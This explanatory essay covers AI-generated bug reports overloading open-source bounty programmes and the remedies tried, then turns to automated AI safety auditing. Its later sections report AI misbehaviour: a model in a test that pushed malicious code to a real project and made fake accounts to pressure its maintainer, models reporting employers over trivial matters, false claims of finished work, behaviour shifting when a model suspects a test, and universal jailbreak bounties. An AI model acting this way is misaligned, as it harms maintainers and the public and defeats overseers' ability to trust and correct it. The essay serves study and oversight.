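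Fuzzers similarly made crashes easy to find, but reliable attacks stayed expensive because it was still hard to build them from crashes. In 2024, the company Crowdfense offered $5–7 million for working attacks on iPhones. Such buyers pay for secret attacks rather than repairs, but their prices show how much more a working attack can be worth than the bug it starts from.

Some bounty programmes have already moved in this direction. In October 2025, MacRumors reported that Apple had doubled its top reward to $2 million and put more emphasis on complete attacks than on individual flaws. If an attack needs several flaws, the researcher must submit the whole chain to receive the advertised reward. For some categories, the researcher must also prove success by reaching a "target flag", a marker Apple has placed in the system.

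These rules pay for proof of impact, which is only part of what the picture library's volunteers needed. Such proof is also becoming easier to produce, as Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on Firefox showed, so by the same argument the reward for it should eventually fall too. The scarce work would then be judging how much a flaw matters to real users and reviewing the fix, and outsiders are poorly placed to do either.

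The cost model also can't predict what companies will pay, and Pesoli and colleagues say it doesn't represent supply and demand. If a company can use the same tools to find, check and repair a vulnerability for $1,120, it has no reason to pay an outsider $5,000 to do so. It might pay for better reports instead, or close the bounty programme and spend the money on its own engineers.

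## Which changes to the rules have helped?

Programmes have tried four kinds of remedy: they have stopped paying for reports or stopped taking them, restricted who may report, demanded more evidence with each report, or had someone check findings before they reach the maintainers. Any of these can shorten a maintainer's queue, but some do it by preventing useless work and others by handing the work to someone else.

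### Closing and pausing

Google runs a separate bounty programme for the open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go. Since 1 October 2026 it has not accepted new reports of flaws in the code itself. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority" of them invalid (Markovic 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause does not affect earlier reports or reports about the supply chain, the systems that build and deliver the software (Poireault 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not promised to start accepting reports of code flaws again.

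Google no longer offers up to $31,337 for finding a flaw in its open-source projects. In the meantime, it suggests that researchers try its other programmes or its Patch Rewards Program, which still pays for security improvements to those projects.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne hosts, used money from software companies to pay people who found or fixed flaws in open-source projects. It stopped taking submissions at the end of March 2026. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for discoveries and 20% for repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne said AI had made finding flaws so much easier that this split had to change.

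That decision also stopped the bounties at Node.js, a volunteer-run project whose software runs JavaScript outside the browser. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had relied on the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016 and has no budget of its own for rewards.

Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, stopped paying for reports of flaws in the spring. It still evaluates reports, fixes valid flaws and credits the finders, but it ignores reports that the sender hasn't checked by hand, according to heise's *Due to AI*. The company told people who had previously reported flaws that it wanted fewer low-effort AI reports, according to a message ph00lt0 shared in *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*.

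| Programme | What stopped | What continues | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's open-source programme | New reports of flaws in the code | Supply-chain reports, earlier reports | No date, update due in early 2027 |
| Internet Bug Bounty | All new submissions | Nothing for new reporters | No date |
| Node.js | Payments | Reports and triage | Until someone funds it |
| Nextcloud | Payments | Reports, fixes and credit | "Temporarily", no date |

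Only the first two turn reports away. Node.js and Nextcloud have stopped paying for reports but still triage them, which helps only if the money was attracting the bad reports. The best evidence on that comes from curl, where reports reached about twice their old rate within months after it ended its bounty. Even without a bounty, a report that costs a dollar to produce may be worth sending to get a CVE number or the triagers' verdict.

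Turning reports away saves time while it lasts, as the curl team found in July. But the flaws are still in the software, and attackers can look for them while the programme is closed.

### Deposits

A deposit makes bad reports expensive without closing the programme to good ones. In the earlier example, a reporter who could produce a report for $1 had reason to send it if the chance of earning a $500 bounty was above 0.2%. Suppose the programme also takes a $50 deposit and keeps it if the report is invalid. With p for the chance that the report earns the bounty, the expected profit is:

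500p − 50(1 − p) − 1

This is above zero only if p is greater than 51 ÷ 550, or about 9%. At that rate, triagers would check about 11 reports for each bounty, compared with 500 without the deposit.

The deposit affects a careful researcher much less. Someone who spends $200 worth of time on a report needs a 40% chance of payment to break even without the deposit and about 45% with it.

Real deposits are milder than this. Cantina, a bounty platform, lets programmes require one and gives $10 as an example. Cantina says the deposits are meant partly to deter AI-generated submissions and exaggerated severity ratings. But it keeps the money only in specific cases such as spam, not whenever a report is rejected. If it kept a $10 deposit for one invalid report in five, a guess would break even with only a 0.6% chance of being valid. Cantina's rule is fairer to people who make honest mistakes, but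 it deters far fewer guesses.

The bounty programme for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, requires reporters to "burn", or permanently destroy, a small amount of the currency to submit a report. They get no refund, even if the report is valid. This charges good reporters as well as bad ones, but nobody has to decide who deserves their money back, and nobody profits from a rejection. By contrast, a platform that keeps forfeited deposits has a small financial reason to call a report spam.

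Stenberg has rejected the idea of a deposit for curl because it conflicts with the openness of open source, according to the technology site LeadDev. A small payment can also be an obstacle for a student, or for someone whose bank can't easily send money abroad.

### Track records and private tiers

Other gates depend on the reporter's past reports. HackerOne gives each reporter a "signal" score, which is their average number of reputation points per report. Node.js began to require a signal of at least 1.0 after receiving more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. Briefly's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* puts the usual number at six or seven a month.

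A score of 1.0 is a fairly low bar for a professional. Under HackerOne's points system, a reporter with one accepted report and one marked not applicable averages exactly 1.0. A reporter would fail if fewer than half of their reports were accepted and all the others were marked not applicable.

At first, newcomers with no score could still send a few reports. Node.js ended that allowance on 19 February 2026, so a newcomer now has to contact the security team through the chat service Slack. Greg Otto, the journalist who found a real flaw in a WordPress plugin on the first attempt, could not have reported a flaw to Node.js through HackerOne. Newcomers can still report flaws through Slack, but the same volunteers still have to read those messages.

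GitHub's bounty programme, which covers the company's own products, combines a signal requirement with two levels of pay. GitHub (2026) introduced the system for reports sent from 27 July:

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for the higher level with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Invited researchers also get faster replies. Newcomers without a sufficient signal can send up to four reports while they build a record.

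The limit of four reports probably does more to stop cheap guesses than the lower pay. With a $250 bounty, a report that costs $1 breaks even at a 0.4% chance of success, but four such reports would have less than a 2% chance of earning any bounty. A determined spammer could open more accounts, as people have done on Bugcrowd.

GitHub says researchers now earn more "by submitting better", not by submitting more. That is mostly true, although seven low-severity findings also earn an invitation. Two people who find equally dangerous flaws can still receive very different sums, because a newcomer gets $10,000 for a critical flaw and $30,000 only for the next one.

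Several platforms for blockchain software have similar rules. Immunefi limits a new account to one report a day until a report earns money, and Sherlock withholds payment from researchers with too few valid reports. None of these organisations has published a before-and-after comparison that separates the effect of its rules from the effects of other changes.

### Can anti-spam rules make a company less safe?

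*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the possible drawbacks of such rules. In the model, skilled researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws in a company's software. The company pays a bounty if a researcher finds a flaw first and suffers damage if an attacker does.

The company first sets its bounty. Researchers then join if their expected profit covers the cost of taking part, and everyone decides how hard to search. Deposits, report limits and demands for working demonstrations all raise the cost of taking part for researchers, but not for attackers, who never use the platform.

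The company wants to minimise:

damage from attacks + bounties paid + β × total effort by researchers

β ("beta") is the checking work that each unit of search effort creates. In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. The costs are in arbitrary units.

| β | Company's cost before | Company's cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
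| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

Strict rules hurt the company when checking is cheap, because attackers face fewer rivals and win more races, but they help once checking is expensive enough that the savings exceed the extra damage. The break-even β is about 0.21, or about 0.12 if each attack does a third as much damage, so strict rules are riskier for companies that have more to lose from an attack.

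Oyama and colleagues found a break-even point in all fourteen sets of numbers they tried, although in five of them the stricter rules drove every researcher away. The result also depends on the company leaving its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that adjusts the bounty after each rule change gains nothing from the rules, because it could already have reduced the number of researchers by paying less.

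The harm may also be hard to notice. The remaining researchers have fewer rivals and search harder, so each one's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. A platform that tracks success per researcher would see that rate improve even as attackers found more of the flaws.

But the model leaves out the main benefit of the rules, which is stopping slop, because all its reports come from skilled researchers looking for severe flaws. It shows what a company might lose by deterring good researchers, but not whether a gate is worthwhile overall. Its numbers are also illustrative, and with more realistic success rates for attackers, the break-even point falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. If attackers and researchers mostly look for different flaws, losing researchers matters even less.

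Oyama and colleagues offer a test that a company can apply to its own records. A rule has helped if it saves more than the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the damage from one exploited flaw. For example, if a company saves $300,000 in triage and bounties but receives two fewer such reports, and each exploited flaw would cost it $100,000, the rule has helped because the missing reports could cost at most $200,000. If each exploited flaw would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might not find either unreported flaw.

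### Ellis's objection to gates

Bugcrowd's founder, Ellis, accepts gates as a stopgap but thinks they are the wrong long-term answer. "If someone finds a vulnerability, they've found a vulnerability", Ellis writes, and a company that refuses the report still has the flaw. Ellis would rather improve the queue and give researchers better education and tools so that fewer bad reports arrive.

Restricting who can submit reports does exclude some real flaws, as the objection says, but a team with too many reports to read also misses real flaws. The overwhelmed team in the earlier example had time for only 1,000 of its 10,000 reports, so it found about 200 of the 2,000 real flaws. Suppose established researchers sent 4,000 of those reports, including 1,400 of the real flaws. If the team accepted reports only from them, it would find about 350 real flaws, even though it would miss all 600 that newcomers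 reported.

If the team had time to check every report, the same gate would only do harm, because without it the team would find all 2,000. A gate therefore makes sense only while the team can't keep up. But a team that uses a gate has little reason to reconsider, because it never sees what it is missing. It could find out by checking a small random sample of the newcomers' reports.

### Demanding a working reproducer

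A programme can also judge the report instead of the reporter. In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw as submissions increased. The Ethereum programme requires the demonstration to work on a realistic copy of its network.

One engineer's essay, *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, argues that requiring a reproducer cuts the proportion of slop by a factor of ten. That is an opinion without data behind it, but the reasoning is sound, because a model can invent a vulnerability in seconds, but an invented vulnerability won't make the program crash.

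Requiring a reproducer helps only if somebody runs it, since the invented SQLite advisories that JFrog tested also included reproducers. Nextcloud's requirement for screenshots is even weaker, because someone who can invent a debugging session, as one of curl's reporters did, can also fake a screenshot of it. A script that runs on a clean computer is much harder to fake, and software can do the first check without taking up anyone's time.

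Another easy safeguard is to ask reporters which version they tested. A maintainer can then quickly check whether that version contains the supposedly flawed function.

The rule also excludes some real problems. Oyama and colleagues recount how the security company GitGuardian reported private keys that had leaked onto the internet. Triagers closed the reports without paying because they wanted proof that an attacker could exploit the keys. GitGuardian would have had to break in with the keys to provide that proof. A programme that demands demonstrations therefore needs an exception for flaws that nobody can safely or legally demonstrate.

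A reproducer also doesn't guarantee that the reporter can help afterwards. Robinson of OpenSSF told Axios that many people who send reports now lack the knowledge to answer maintainers' follow-up questions.

### Does an AI-written patch prove understanding?

Some projects also ask for a fix. Writing a patch used to require understanding the flaw, so a patch was good evidence that its author did. Now a reporter can ask the model that found the flaw to write the patch too, and send the report and the patch without reading either.

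A patch doesn't prove that the model understood the flaw either. It can stop the crash without fixing the cause, or it can add a new flaw, as one of the patches sent to curl in November would have done.

Asking the reporter for a prediction is a better test. For example, the picture library reserves four bytes for a picture 1,073,741,825 pixels wide, and a maintainer could ask how many it would reserve for a picture one pixel wider. Someone who understands the overflow can work out that the answer is eight without running the program, and the maintainer can then run it to check. But a reporter can pass this question to a model too, so a correct answer shows only that either the reporter or the model understands the cause.

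It may not matter to maintainers whether a patch came from the reporter's own understanding or from a tool. They need a correct explanation and someone who will take responsibility if the patch causes trouble. The difference matters more for credit, because a programme that pays extra for a patch is paying for useful work and should not assume that it is also rewarding the reporter's insight.

How much work a patch saves is also disputed. Stenberg says the fix is usually the quick part at curl. The maintainers of Netty, a library for network programs, say fixing is now the hard part and depends entirely on their limited time. They may mean different things by "fixing", since a maintainer could count the time spent understanding a flaw as part of the fix or as a separate step.

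Some maintainers don't need the reporter to supply a patch. Engineers at Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws to the maintainers of aiohttp, a library for web programs. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours.

Others have started using AI on their side of the exchange. A maintainer who writes the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland has an agent assess incoming reports, then repeatedly challenges the agent's verdict until it either produces a long explanation for the sender's AI or convinces the maintainer that the flaw is real. The maintainer pays much more attention after realising that a person is at the other end. Having been too trusting in the past, the maintainer now demands far stronger evidence, which saves time but raises the risk of dismissing a real flaw.

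### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

The remaining remedy is for whoever runs the tool to check its findings before reporting them. In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft published the results of a pilot called Codename MDASH. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects, including Netty and ImageMagick, a widely used image editor.

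蕃新聞's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, describes the stages:

1. Microsoft's security model, MAI Cyber, scanned the code.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix.
4. The team sent the maintainers a private report with the suggested fix.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release.

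The researchers spent about two days on manual checks for each project. If that means one person working two eight-hour days, the pilot's checks took 96 hours, or about an hour per report. If all seven researchers worked on every project, the checks took 672 hours, or nearly seven hours per report.

An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. At that rate, the maintainers needed at most 50 to 100 hours to read all 99 reports. Reading even 2,000 raw findings would have taken them at least 1,000 hours. So the pilot probably saved volunteers more time than Microsoft spent on it, even on the higher estimate.

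These are the organisers' own figures, and Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time. The six projects also came from a group that GitHub already funds to improve security, so their maintainers may have been unusually willing to help. The counts don't show how many real flaws the researchers threw away with the false alarms.

In GitHub Security Lab's own audits, one of its researchers checks every report that its AI tools produce, according to Zorz (2026) in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*.

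### Patch the Planet

A larger effort, Patch the Planet, pairs engineers from Trail of Bits with open-source maintainers and gives them OpenAI's models. In the first week, in June 2026, dozens of engineers worked on 19 projects. They opened 64 public pull requests and filed 51 public issues. By the time Trail of Bits published *Introducing Patch the Planet*, maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix.

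Some of the 37 merged pull requests added tests or automatic security checks rather than repairing vulnerabilities, and others added features that maintainers had wanted for a while. Trail of Bits thinks these additions may have been its best contributions.

The week also took a lot of labour. Two dozen engineers working 40 hours each would have spent 960 hours, or about eight hours for each of the 115 public pull requests and issues. The time per finding was lower, because that count leaves out many private reports.

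The effort has since grown to 70 codebases. A public tracker run by Trail of Bits lists:

- 2,036 potential bugs reported
- 1,357 of them confirmed
- 466 fixes merged
- 213 fixes waiting for the maintainers.

About two thirds of the reports were confirmed, so even expert checking leaves maintainers with some false alarms, duplicates or disagreements. Maintainers had merged fixes for about a third of the confirmed bugs. Otto (2026) reports in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* that OpenAI gave similar totals in October, with 661 patches developed and 458 accepted.

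Michael Aiello, an OpenAI security executive, said at the event Otto covered that most AI-generated reports probably describe real bugs of some kind. Maintainers stop taking them because they can't tell which ones are worth their time. He advised finders to write reports that one person can read and to use their own resources to coordinate disclosure. OpenAI did this for the PHP flaws, and Aiello admitted it had not gone perfectly.

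### Maintainers write down what matters

Trail of Bits found that software can remove duplicate reports fairly easily, but false alarms and inflated severity ratings are harder to fix. Without guidance, the models rated everything as critical. The best remedy was a document from the project explaining what the project tries to protect and what it leaves to its users.

Such a document is called a threat model. For the picture library, it might say that anyone may supply a picture but that the program calling the library is trustworthy. A crash that requires a hostile calling program would then be out of scope, and a tool could leave it out of its report. Agents need this information about real use to judge severity.

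The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, tried this on a large scale. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes a three-day scan of 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026. Before the scan, 75 project committees wrote threat models with the help of an AI tool, and the foundation's security team reviewed every one.

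Scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scanning without one, because the scanner did less work rediscovering decisions the developers had already made. Each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. The foundation also ranked findings by how people actually use the software, so that volunteers would not spend time on severe flaws in code that nobody can reach.

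The foundation reported few false alarms but did not say how many there were, or how many findings were accepted and fixed. Repairs were still under way when it published the results in September. The only measured benefit so far is therefore the saving on the scans, which went to whoever was paying for the model. The larger saving should come later, if maintainers no longer have to explain to each new reporter why some behaviour is intended.

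### Do checked findings get fixed more often?

Individuals can make this effort, not just large companies. One researcher built an AI pipeline for software written in the language Rust and confirmed 63 findings by running a demonstration of each. The researcher sent 71 reports, and maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 by early August, according to a mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2026).

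| Source of the reports | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codename MDASH | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| The Rust pipeline | 71 | 33 (includes other resolutions) | 46% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

An outside count for Anthropic is even lower. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Some fixes may be hard for an outsider to trace.

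The suggested fixes and the willing maintainers are more likely explanations for the differences than the number of reports. Although MDASH was a smaller effort, its team sent each project about 16 reports, while Anthropic sent an average of about seven. Most of Anthropic's reports also reached maintainers without a check by an outside firm.

The table can't show which of these differences mattered most. To find out, somebody would have to send maintainers half of a set of confirmed flaws with a checked fix and the other half without one, then compare how long they spent on each.

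### Who does the work instead?

| Remedy | What maintainers no longer do | Who pays for that |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing reports | All triage, while the refusal lasts | Users, if attackers find the flaws |
| Stopping payments | Perhaps some triage | Finders, who work for nothing |
| Deposits and signal limits | Check cheap guesses | Honest newcomers, who pay or stay out |
| Reproducers | Work out how to trigger the failure | Reporters |
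| Patches | Write a first version of the fix | Reporters, or their AI tools |
| Checking before sending | Sort out most false alarms and duplicates | The finder's own staff |
| Threat models | Argue repeatedly about what is in scope | Maintainers, once |

A deposit or a required reproducer can reduce the total amount of work, because some worthless reports never get written and software can reject others. Threat models can also reduce it, because a maintainer can answer a question once rather than repeatedly. Checking findings before reporting them mostly moves work from maintainers to someone who is on a salary and chose to run the tool. Each finding still takes that person an hour or more.

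That seems fairer than leaving the work to volunteers, and large companies could afford it. At the MDASH pilot's rate of one to seven hours per report, checking all 5,087 of Anthropic's reports would take roughly 5,000 to 35,000 hours, or a year's work for 3 to 17 people.

However, careful companies can't stop strangers from sending raw findings. The curl project was one of the first 19 to take part in Patch the Planet in June 2026, but its maintainers still had to stop taking reports for all of July.

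## What does this mean for AI-assisted safety research?

AI companies now use AI models to look for bad behaviour in other AI models, such as lying to a user or helping with a crime. This is part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. These tools have the same limitation as fuzzers, because they can show that a model misbehaved before anyone knows why, how much it matters or how to prevent it.

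### How an automated audit works

Anthropic released the auditing tool Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops AI evaluations, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral. Other companies do similar work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

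Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model admits that it hasn't finished a dull task. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the procedure, applied here to an invented case:

1. The researcher writes a seed, a short description of the situation to create. Petri comes with more than 170 of them.
2. An AI model called the auditor turns the seed into a scene. It tells the model under test, the target, to act as a bookkeeping assistant. Then it plays a finance manager who wants 200 invoices checked.
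3. The auditor also makes up the results of the target's tools. After 40 invoices, it reports that the other files won't open. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can rewind it and try something else, for up to 30 turns.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript (the record of the conversation) and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities. It justifies each score by citing particular messages.
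5. People read the transcripts that the judge found most worrying.

If the target tells the manager that it has checked all 200 invoices, the judge should give the transcript a high score for deception.

An audit produces a lot to read. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditors, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need about 60 hours to read all the transcripts for one target.

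### How accurate are the judges?

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI judges for a related tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. They scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the judges' scores with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order as the humans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75.

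With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be from about 0.74 to 0.93. The team had also refined its instructions by studying these two judges' mistakes, which probably helped the judges. Opus 4.1 agreed with people more on clearly fine or clearly bad transcripts than on those in between.

The team also had each judge score the same 50 transcripts five times. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot for some behaviours. Consistency is useful, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake.

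Planted failures are a better test of the whole procedure because the researchers know the right answer. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, hid those instructions from the auditor and the judge, and compared the results with those of ordinary models. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which was just as common in the ordinary model.

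*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a person working with an automated auditing agent. The pair correctly identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. With only five models, the test was very small. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so the result doesn't show that the pair would catch a model that tried to.

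Human review also won't catch the failures that the judge missed if people read only the transcripts it selects. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 362 transcripts, and the team also reads 50 of the other 342, chosen at random. Even if all 50 were fine, nearly 20 of the unread transcripts could plausibly be bad.

### Safety bounties

AI companies also pay outsiders to find ways around their models' safeguards. These programmes mostly concern "universal jailbreaks", single methods that make a model answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

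In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a new safety filter. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight levels of the test, and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. In the same year, OpenAI ran a bounty for biological risks that offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to defeat all ten of its test questions. OpenAI could also choose to give smaller awards for partial success.

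Under both offers, only the first team to succeed had a right to the main reward, even if a second team's method was equally good. Anthropic turned out to be more generous than its terms required. As with most software bounties, neither offer required anyone to explain why the safeguard failed.

These bounties are fairly easy to judge because the company writes a list of questions in advance and can check whether the model answered them. Nobody can write such a list for an audit that looks for behaviour no one has thought of yet.

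### The five steps, applied to a model

The false claim about the invoices can go through the same five steps as the crash in the picture library.

| Step | Picture library | Bookkeeping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone observes the failure | The fuzzer logs a crash | The judge flags a transcript with a false claim |
| 2. Others can reproduce it | The same picture crashes the library again | The same set-up produces a false claim in 12 of 50 new runs |
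| 3. Someone knows the root cause | A multiplication overflows | In training, graders rewarded reports of finished work without checking the files |
| 4. Someone knows the impact | An attacker could run code | Real users rely on checks that never happened |
| 5. A fix exists | The library refuses such widths | The company retrains the model and the false claims become rare |

An automated audit of an AI model can also report the same flaw many times. The same training mistake could make the model falsely claim to have read a contract, tested a program or phoned a customer. An auditor that tried all of these would produce dozens of bad transcripts with one cause, much as nine bugs in cxxfilt produced thousands of crashes.

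Automated tools can create this repetition by design. Bloom has a setting that makes it write ten scenarios and then vary each one until it has 50, so a report of "50 tests" may cover only ten distinct situations.

Work with the first version of Petri shows how much the later steps can add. Anthropic noticed that several models, acting as agents inside invented companies, tried to report their employers for wrongdoing. One such transcript alone might look like good judgment. The researchers then varied the scene one part at a time. The models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, or when the wrongdoing was less serious. But some models tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were partly following the pattern of a familiar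 story, which is a very different problem from excessive concern about harm.

That experiment showed what triggers the behaviour, but not what in the models' training produced it, which would be the equivalent of the faulty multiplication.

### The same test can give a different result

A model can behave badly in one run and well in the next with the same set-up, whereas the picture that crashes the library will crash it every time.

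In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the computer security skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

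Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If every run carried the same 21% risk, someone who tried to reproduce the problem five times would see nothing wrong about 31% of the time. Under the Linux kernel developers' standard, a failure nobody can reproduce isn't a security bug. A triager who applied that standard here might close a true and alarming report.

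Showing that a fix works takes even more runs. To be 95% confident that a behaviour now occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, a company needs about 300 runs without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. For the picture library, one run would show whether the saved picture still causes a crash.

For the same reason, a duplicate is worth more in safety research than in software. A second crash from the same picture adds almost nothing, but a second team that sees the same behaviour in a model, using its own prompts and its own judge, gives evidence that the first result wasn't due to bad luck or a bad judge. A programme that pays nothing for duplicates would discourage this work. The second team needs to work independently, because two teams that run Petri's built-in seeds with the same auditor have largely done the same experiment.

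Whether the behaviour is found can also depend on the choice of auditor. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 could barely bring out a planted trait that other auditors brought out easily. As with fuzzing, a clean result is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### There is no sanitizer for deception

AddressSanitizer works because the rules for memory are exact, but nobody has an equally exact rule for deception. If the bookkeeping assistant says "I've gone through the invoices", one reader may call it a lie and another a vague but true statement.

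Researchers usually handle this with a threshold. Bloom counts a behaviour as present if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10. That makes results easy to compare, but a small change in the judge's instructions could move many borderline transcripts from 6 to 7, and the behaviour would seem more common even though the model hadn't changed.

The model's own account of its actions doesn't settle the question either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in a simulation to find out why the model had attacked a real person. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results with models from other companies.

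An investigator who only read the model's reasoning might therefore have concluded that it had made an honest mistake. That reasoning needs checking, just as the explanation in an AI-written vulnerability report does.

Investigators may also have less evidence to work with in future. AISI tracks several properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

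### Retraining can work without an explanation

When a model lies, the company usually trains it further, which makes lying less common and may change other behaviour as well. The company can't fix the model by changing one line, as two volunteers can with the picture library.

AI agents can already do much of this work for well-known problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten such failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and tried to improve its scores on publicly available safety tests. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had not used, to Petri audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods also beat those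 of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because eight hours is a short time to develop a training method. Still, the result shows that the fifth step can be automated while the third often remains undone. An agent can find training data that reduces deception without anyone learning why the model was deceptive. If the cause is still there, the behaviour could return in situations the tests don't cover, just as a software flaw can survive a patch that rejects only one exact width.

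Even experts with access to the transcripts can disagree about whether a problem has been fixed. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement may have come from better training, or the models may have behaved better because they knew they were being tested, in which case the problem may not have been fixed.

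### Models that suspect a test

Unlike an image-processing library being fuzzed, many AI models can tell when they are being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently. Anthropic tries to measure whether it does by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether this made the model look better or worse than it is, or by how much. The objection is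 fair, because without that information a reader knows the audit is biased but can't correct for it.

Researchers can make the tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds by hand and added a filter that makes the auditor redo anything implausible. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities to misbehave were now so well hidden among ordinary material that the models missed them. Someone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken this for better behaviour.

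AISI's investigators recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. That is sensible, since Mythos 5 thought it was in a simulation when the people involved were real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave with a real user.

### Teams of agents check less

An audit or a research project may soon involve many agents with different jobs. A recent experiment suggests that we can't count on them to catch one another's mistakes.

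*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) on the same job. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

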